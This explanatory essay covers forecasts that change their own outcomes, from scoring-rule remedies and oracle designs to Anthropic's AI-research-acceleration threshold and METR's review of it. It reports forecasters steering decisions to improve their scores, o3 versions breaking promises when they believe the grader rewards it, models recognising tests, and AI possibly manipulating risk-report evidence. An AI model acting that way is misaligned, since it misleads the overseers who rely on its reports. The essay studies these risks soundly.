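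It is easier to check whether a model is stable than whether it is optimal. A company can test stability by retraining the model on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, proving that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data that each would have produced. A system therefore usually has to learn a lot about how people react to forecasts before it can find the best-scoring one.

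Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction market prices are also close to self-consistent forecasts if each trader has little influence on the price. No single trader can then profit much by moving the price to change the outcome.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson considers how a system might come to choose forecasts for their effects without its developers intending it. The system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. It might learn to pursue accuracy on historical data, which its forecasts couldn't affect, and then keep pursuing it in a setting where it knows it has influence. Developers might also build powerful models by some method other than the usual small adjustments.

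Selection can have the same effect, even if the system isn't strategic. A company that tries one system that always reports 5% and another that always reports 70% will buy the first, because its average error is lower. Statistical checks may not reveal the problem, because Perdomo proved that a model can actively shape outcomes and still make forecasts that a given set of tests can't distinguish from the truth.

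### Asking for a forecast of each decision

Asking for separate forecasts with and without funding doesn't remove the incentive. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary accuracy scores can still reward false reports. If the system honestly reports 70% with funding and 5% without, the committee approves the funding and the system's expected error is again 0.21. If it reports 5% for both, the committee declines, the expected error is 0.0475, and nobody tests the false forecast of 5% with funding.

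Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies, one of which is to reward the system mainly for how well things turn out for the company, with a small bonus for accuracy. For example, the system could earn a point for every $1,000 the company gains after funding costs.

| Largest possible accuracy bonus | Expected reward for honesty | Expected reward for reporting 5% twice |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 458 | 241 |
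| 2,000 points | 1,880 | 1,955 |

The system does better by being honest with the small bonus, but by keeping the project from getting funded with the large one. To guarantee honesty about the option the committee picks, the bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between the best option and any other. Here that difference is 250 points, because the project gains the company $300,000 on average with funding and $50,000 without.

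The company must therefore know roughly how much its options differ before it asks for a forecast, and it must put a value on every outcome. That is manageable for spare parts, but Hudson points out that people find it very hard to specify their values in general, which is a central difficulty in making advanced AI safe.

The other remedy is to stop penalizing the system for unpredictability. Expected squared error is (p − f)² + p(1 − p), so the company estimates the second term and subtracts it. With n similar projects, of which a share s succeed, the corrected penalty is

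(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

If the company funds 20 such projects and 14 succeed, a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of −0.011, and one of 50% gets 0.029. The corrected penalty averages (p − f)² over many such groups, so an honest forecast has an average penalty of zero. With the correction, 53.3% is again the best report in the staffing example.

In the funding example, the correction only makes the system indifferent between honest and false reports. Its expected penalty is zero whether it honestly reports 70% and 5% or reports 5% twice, because the false number goes untested. The company also needs at least two similar cases of each decision it takes, so it can't use this method for a single decision such as dismissing its chief executive. Boeken and colleagues checked the formula on simulated data and found it correct on average even for small samples, but the check didn't involve training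 a forecaster.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to have two or more systems forecast each option and to reward each system for being more accurate than its rivals. With two systems, each one's reward is its rival's squared error minus its own. If one system steers the committee toward an easy question, the question is easy for both, so neither gains an advantage.

Suppose the committee believes whichever forecast for an option is more favorable. Both systems report 5% for the project without funding. Their forecasts for the project with funding lead to these results:

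| First system | Second system | Does the committee pay? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Yes | Tie |
| 5% | 5% | No | Tie |
| 5% | 70% | Yes | Second system wins by 0.42 |

If both systems report a false 5%, either can score higher by switching to the truth. The committee then funds the project, and the result reveals the other system's mistake. Hudson proves that this kind of competition leads to the best decision and an honest forecast of its result, and that no other scoring method that treats all outcomes alike can do this. Developers are therefore unlikely to choose the right incentives by accident.

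The proofs assume that every system knows the true probabilities. The committee also has to follow its rule when the forecasts conflict, even though that means ignoring the less favorable one. With exactly two systems, it can average the forecasts instead if its preferences are reasonably consistent.

Vague options can bring the problem back. If the committee asks about "funding" without giving an amount, a system can still influence the amount. Hudson shows that a committee can avoid this by listing very detailed options and halving the list with each round of forecasts. Choosing among 1,000 options would take about ten rounds.

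Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker. The training let each network learn how its forecasts affected the choice of action. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions that the decision maker took but, after some early improvement, much less accurate about actions in general. They had learned to make forecasts that steered the decision maker away from actions that were hard to predict. With competition, accuracy improved on both measures and the decisions were better. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and in one version it did so faster than training in which the network's forecasts had no influence.

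These results are encouraging, but the experiment gave the networks a direct incentive to manipulate. It shows that competition can fix the problem in a very simple setting, and provides little evidence of how often the problem would arise by itself.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to reward a system only when its forecast can't influence anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, the company hides the system's answer from everyone, and an automatic process rewards the system for accuracy once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. The system therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

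*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why rewarding a system only for answers hidden from people removes the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts. What happens after people read an answer doesn't affect the reward, so the system gains nothing by influencing them. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers are hidden only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning.

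Armstrong and O'Rourke tried their design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network to forecast profits. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of that original figure plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after the network published a forecast of 6. A self-consistent forecast for that company, one that would have matched its profit after being published, was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the public ones.

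A forecast meant as a warning succeeds when people act on it and prevent the outcome it predicted. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want the forecasts to be self-defeating. If the manager of the late project would not add staff without a forecast, the system reports a 30% chance of on-time delivery, which prompts her to add them. The OBR's pre-measures forecast is useful to the chancellor for the same reason.

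The design works less well for funding decisions. If the committee normally rejects projects when it has no forecast, the system reports 5%, and the committee learns nothing about what its money could achieve. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine. A company that asks whether a treatment will work must try the treatment when it hides the answer. The ordering system would likewise need funding in some of the hidden cases, so the company would again have to make some decisions without the forecast.

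The company also can't ask a second system the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first system might anticipate this and forecast what happens once people have read the second answer. Only hidden answers can be used for training, so if the company hides one in 100, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. The automatic scoring also has to be secure, because a system that could tamper with it could score well without forecasting well.

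Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a different method for choosing among research projects. The funder lets the system pick one project from a list, funds it along with another chosen at random, and rewards the system for how much better its pick does than the random one. The system then has a reason to find a project that will succeed if funded. The extra grant could be expensive, though, and a single comparison between two projects depends heavily on luck.

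### Whether trained models pursue their score

These incentives matter most if AI systems really do choose their answers to raise their scores. This is hard to find out, because a model that is trying to please its grader and one that is trying to do what its developers want will usually give the same answers. (The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers during training.)

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tests whether models seek reward by changing what they believe about the grader. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want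 honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse.

Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
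| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leaders or even a fictional European law. Their choices among those other authorities changed much less.

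The experiments also included a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned during training to cheat on programming tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior on one choice of style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. A cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original Kimi K2.5.

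This is good evidence that training can produce models that pursue what they believe earns a reward, even against their developers' wishes. But the evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a company normally adds before releasing a model. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a weak effect in another model might only mean that the invented documents hadn't changed its beliefs.

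The study is much weaker evidence about forecasters. None of its tasks involved forecasting, and none let a model change an event by predicting it. To deprive a project of resources in order to improve its own score, a system would need to take into account that a committee will read its forecast, and predict how the committee will react. It would also need to pursue a score that arrives months later. A system trained only on past events has never been rewarded for influencing them. It might still start influencing events to improve its score once it can, as Hudson fears, but neither study tested this.

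Developers could test whether a model uses its forecasts to steer decisions by asking for a project's chance of success if funded, and varying whether the model believes a committee will act on the answer. The honest answer is the same in both cases. If the model gives a lower number when it expects the committee to read it, it may be steering the committee away from a project that is hard to predict. Simply telling the model who will read the answer might not work, because a capable model may recognize the test. Some models recognized the test when Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in the prompt. One chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

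## AI forecasts in company decisions and in developers' safety rules

The easiest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask it to predict elections, prices and other public events, then compare its answers with the results and with skilled people's forecasts. The system can't affect those events, so a good score shows only that it predicts well when its forecasts change nothing. A company that wants help with staffing, inventory or budgets also needs to know whether the system can predict what effects a decision would have, and whether managers decide better after reading its forecasts.

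An experiment could test the causal forecasts. Suppose a company has 40 late projects, and the system gives each an 80% chance of on-time delivery with extra staff and 30% without. The company adds staff to 20 of them, picked at random. If 16 of those and 6 of the others arrive on time, the results match the forecasts. But with so few projects, the true benefit of extra staff could be anywhere from about 23 to 77 percentage points. To find out whether the advice is useful, the company would need a second trial in which only some managers see the forecasts, like the trials recommended for hospital risk scores.

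The closest evidence from the earlier cases concerns older systems. Two randomized trials of early warnings in American schools found little benefit beyond a slight drop in absence, and an airline's analysts inflated the forecasts in a pricing system they didn't trust. Neither case shows how accurate today's AI forecasters are compared with skilled humans, or how far managers follow them. None of the earlier cases covers AI advisers at work in companies, so they can't support a claim that AI advice improves budgets or hiring, or that managers trust it too much.

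More is public about a case in which people forecast AI itself, and in which the forecast sets off safety measures.

### A doubling that Anthropic can observe or expect

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans to do as AI becomes more capable. One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

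The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy illustrates doubling with a hypothetical normal year in which Anthropic triples its computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

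Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three normal years of progress. If that progress depends equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments, tripling its speed takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times at the start and perhaps ten by now, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times, but this is weak support because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a similar criticism in May of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report.

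Anthropic revised the threshold in July to settle a question about cause and effect. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI brings it back to the old rate, AI has doubled the pace. Anthropic still wouldn't count the threshold as met, because progress is no faster than before. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and it admits that this has been hard to define.

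### Estimates close to the line

In August, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was still below a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

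METR read the private version and spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment's figures, most of which use an index that combines many benchmark scores.

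| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 times |
| METR's estimate from the index, November | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, November | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

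These numbers are good evidence that progress has sped up, but they can't show whether the speedup is more or less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra read the November report as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted material.

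METR is less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about the pace. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would be enough for Anthropic's rule, which requires the total pace to double and AI to be a substantial cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI, and METR couldn't publish its main reasons for the 80% estimate.

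On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was a forecast rather than an assessment of that one model.

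There is a good argument for letting a forecast count, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. Forecasters have also been slow to anticipate acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

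### What Anthropic has to do

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Its plan for this stage has five parts:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or by other AI systems
- systematic tests of Claude's behavior and tendencies
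- internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- published risk reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic had already completed one of these goals, the testing goal, on October 6, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal covered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison used those against biological weapons.

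The policy also recommends much more demanding measures for the whole industry, such as security that would stop even a state-backed team from stealing a model. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unless other companies do too. It commits to delaying development or release if it has a clear lead in developing a model that crosses the threshold, or if all its competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe and Anthropic can't yet match them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. The first version of the policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pausing if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

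A forecast may also trigger fewer requirements than an observation would. The policy requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no existing model has, it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet. The plan for this stage includes outside review anyway, but the detailed rules, such as giving reviewers a nearly unredacted report and asking for public comments within 30 days, are part of the requirement for highly capable models. Anthropic could resolve this by applying those rules to its next report, due by February 2027.

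### How the response could change the pace

Safety measures take people and computing power that could have gone into faster progress, so the forecast could be self-defeating. Cotra's simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. In a normal year, computing power and better methods each contribute one unit of progress. At double the pace, computing power still contributes one unit and methods contribute three. If Anthropic keeps a share s of its research labor on improving capabilities and moves the rest to security, the pace relative to normal is

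(1 + 3√s)/2

With s at 100%, the pace is 2. Moving a tenth of the labor lowers it to about 1.92, and moving half lowers it to 1.56. The model is crude because it assumes that the move takes effect at once and that security work contributes nothing to capabilities.

Even a small effect makes the rule hard to apply when the forecast is near the threshold. Suppose Anthropic moves a tenth of its research labor whenever it expects to reach a pace of 2. If it expects 2.05 and acts, the pace falls below 2 and the forecast looks like a false alarm. If it forecasts the lower figure, it has no reason to act, and the pace rises to 2.05. Whatever Anthropic forecasts, its response makes the forecast wrong, as with the manager who adds staff only to projects that look late. Anthropic can avoid this by forecasting what the pace would be without extra measures, much as the OBR's first forecast leaves out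 the chancellor's next budget.

The forecast could also be self-fulfilling. Anthropic announced it while preparing to sell shares, and investors who expect faster progress may supply more money for computing power. The company had already committed to $895.4 billion of compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Rivals may respond to the forecast by automating more of their own research. Anthropic said it made redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks publishing the evidence could change the progress it is forecasting.

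Outside forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI a company would prefer to the best human researchers will arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If their warning persuades governments or companies to slow down, a later arrival won't show that they were wrong. Anthropic's chief executive similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on what developers and societies do.

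### Reasons to shade the estimate

Anthropic has reasons to favor either a high or a low estimate. A low one postpones costly security work and close outside scrutiny, and avoids alarming customers and regulators. The August report fits this pattern, since "less than 2" was literally true of 1.97 but gave readers a different impression from the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. But Anthropic may have sincerely believed its estimate was too high, as it wrote in private, and most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

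A high estimate could help sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the original filing to mean that AI-driven self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. A high estimate also supports Amodei's case for slowing the whole industry. But investors can sue over exaggerations and omitted risks, which gives Anthropic a reason not to overstate or understate the estimate.

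The current policy's weaker obligations probably make it easier for Anthropic to be honest about whether it has reached the threshold. It can declare the threshold met and continue working, whereas a rule that forced it to stop work at a factor of two could have made the difference between 1.97 and 2.00 worth billions of dollars.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes some counterweights. The company must by law balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the board. But under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final judgment on a risk report. The board and the trust have to approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would be dangerous anyway.

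METR has its own interests. Anthropic didn't pay it but gave it free use of its models, and METR acknowledges similar help from several other AI companies. It also needs the companies' permission to do this kind of work again, which gives it a reason to be gentle. But an organization that exists to warn about AI might lean toward alarm. METR's record is reassuring about the risk of being too gentle, since it publicly found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and later that the August report understated the acceleration.

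AI systems may also come to influence the estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI does much of the analysis behind such reports, reviewers will have to consider whether it has manipulated the evidence. A model trained to produce answers its grader likes might do this. To learn whether Claude's reviews improve these decisions, Anthropic would have to record what its staff concluded before and after reading them, then check which conclusions were right.

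### What outsiders can check

Anyone can test Anthropic's released models, but Mowshowitz points out that those models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released, and even METR didn't have unrestricted access to those.

METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but couldn't publish them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was still free to state its overall conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected them. METR's assessment is therefore more credible than Anthropic's word alone, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

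The forecast itself is even harder to check. As Zinner notes, the filing gives no size or date for the expected speed-up and doesn't identify the models that would cause it. So no result could prove the forecast wrong. Anthropic could fix this by giving METR a dated forecast now and letting METR publish it a year later, when the details would be less useful to rivals. For example, Anthropic might predict that over the next six months its benchmark index will rise 2.3 times as fast as before if the company takes no new measures, and 2.2 times as fast if it carries out its plan. It would also need to record how much labor and computing power it moved to safety work. Otherwise, if the index rose only 1.6 times as fast, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been too high or the response had slowed progress.
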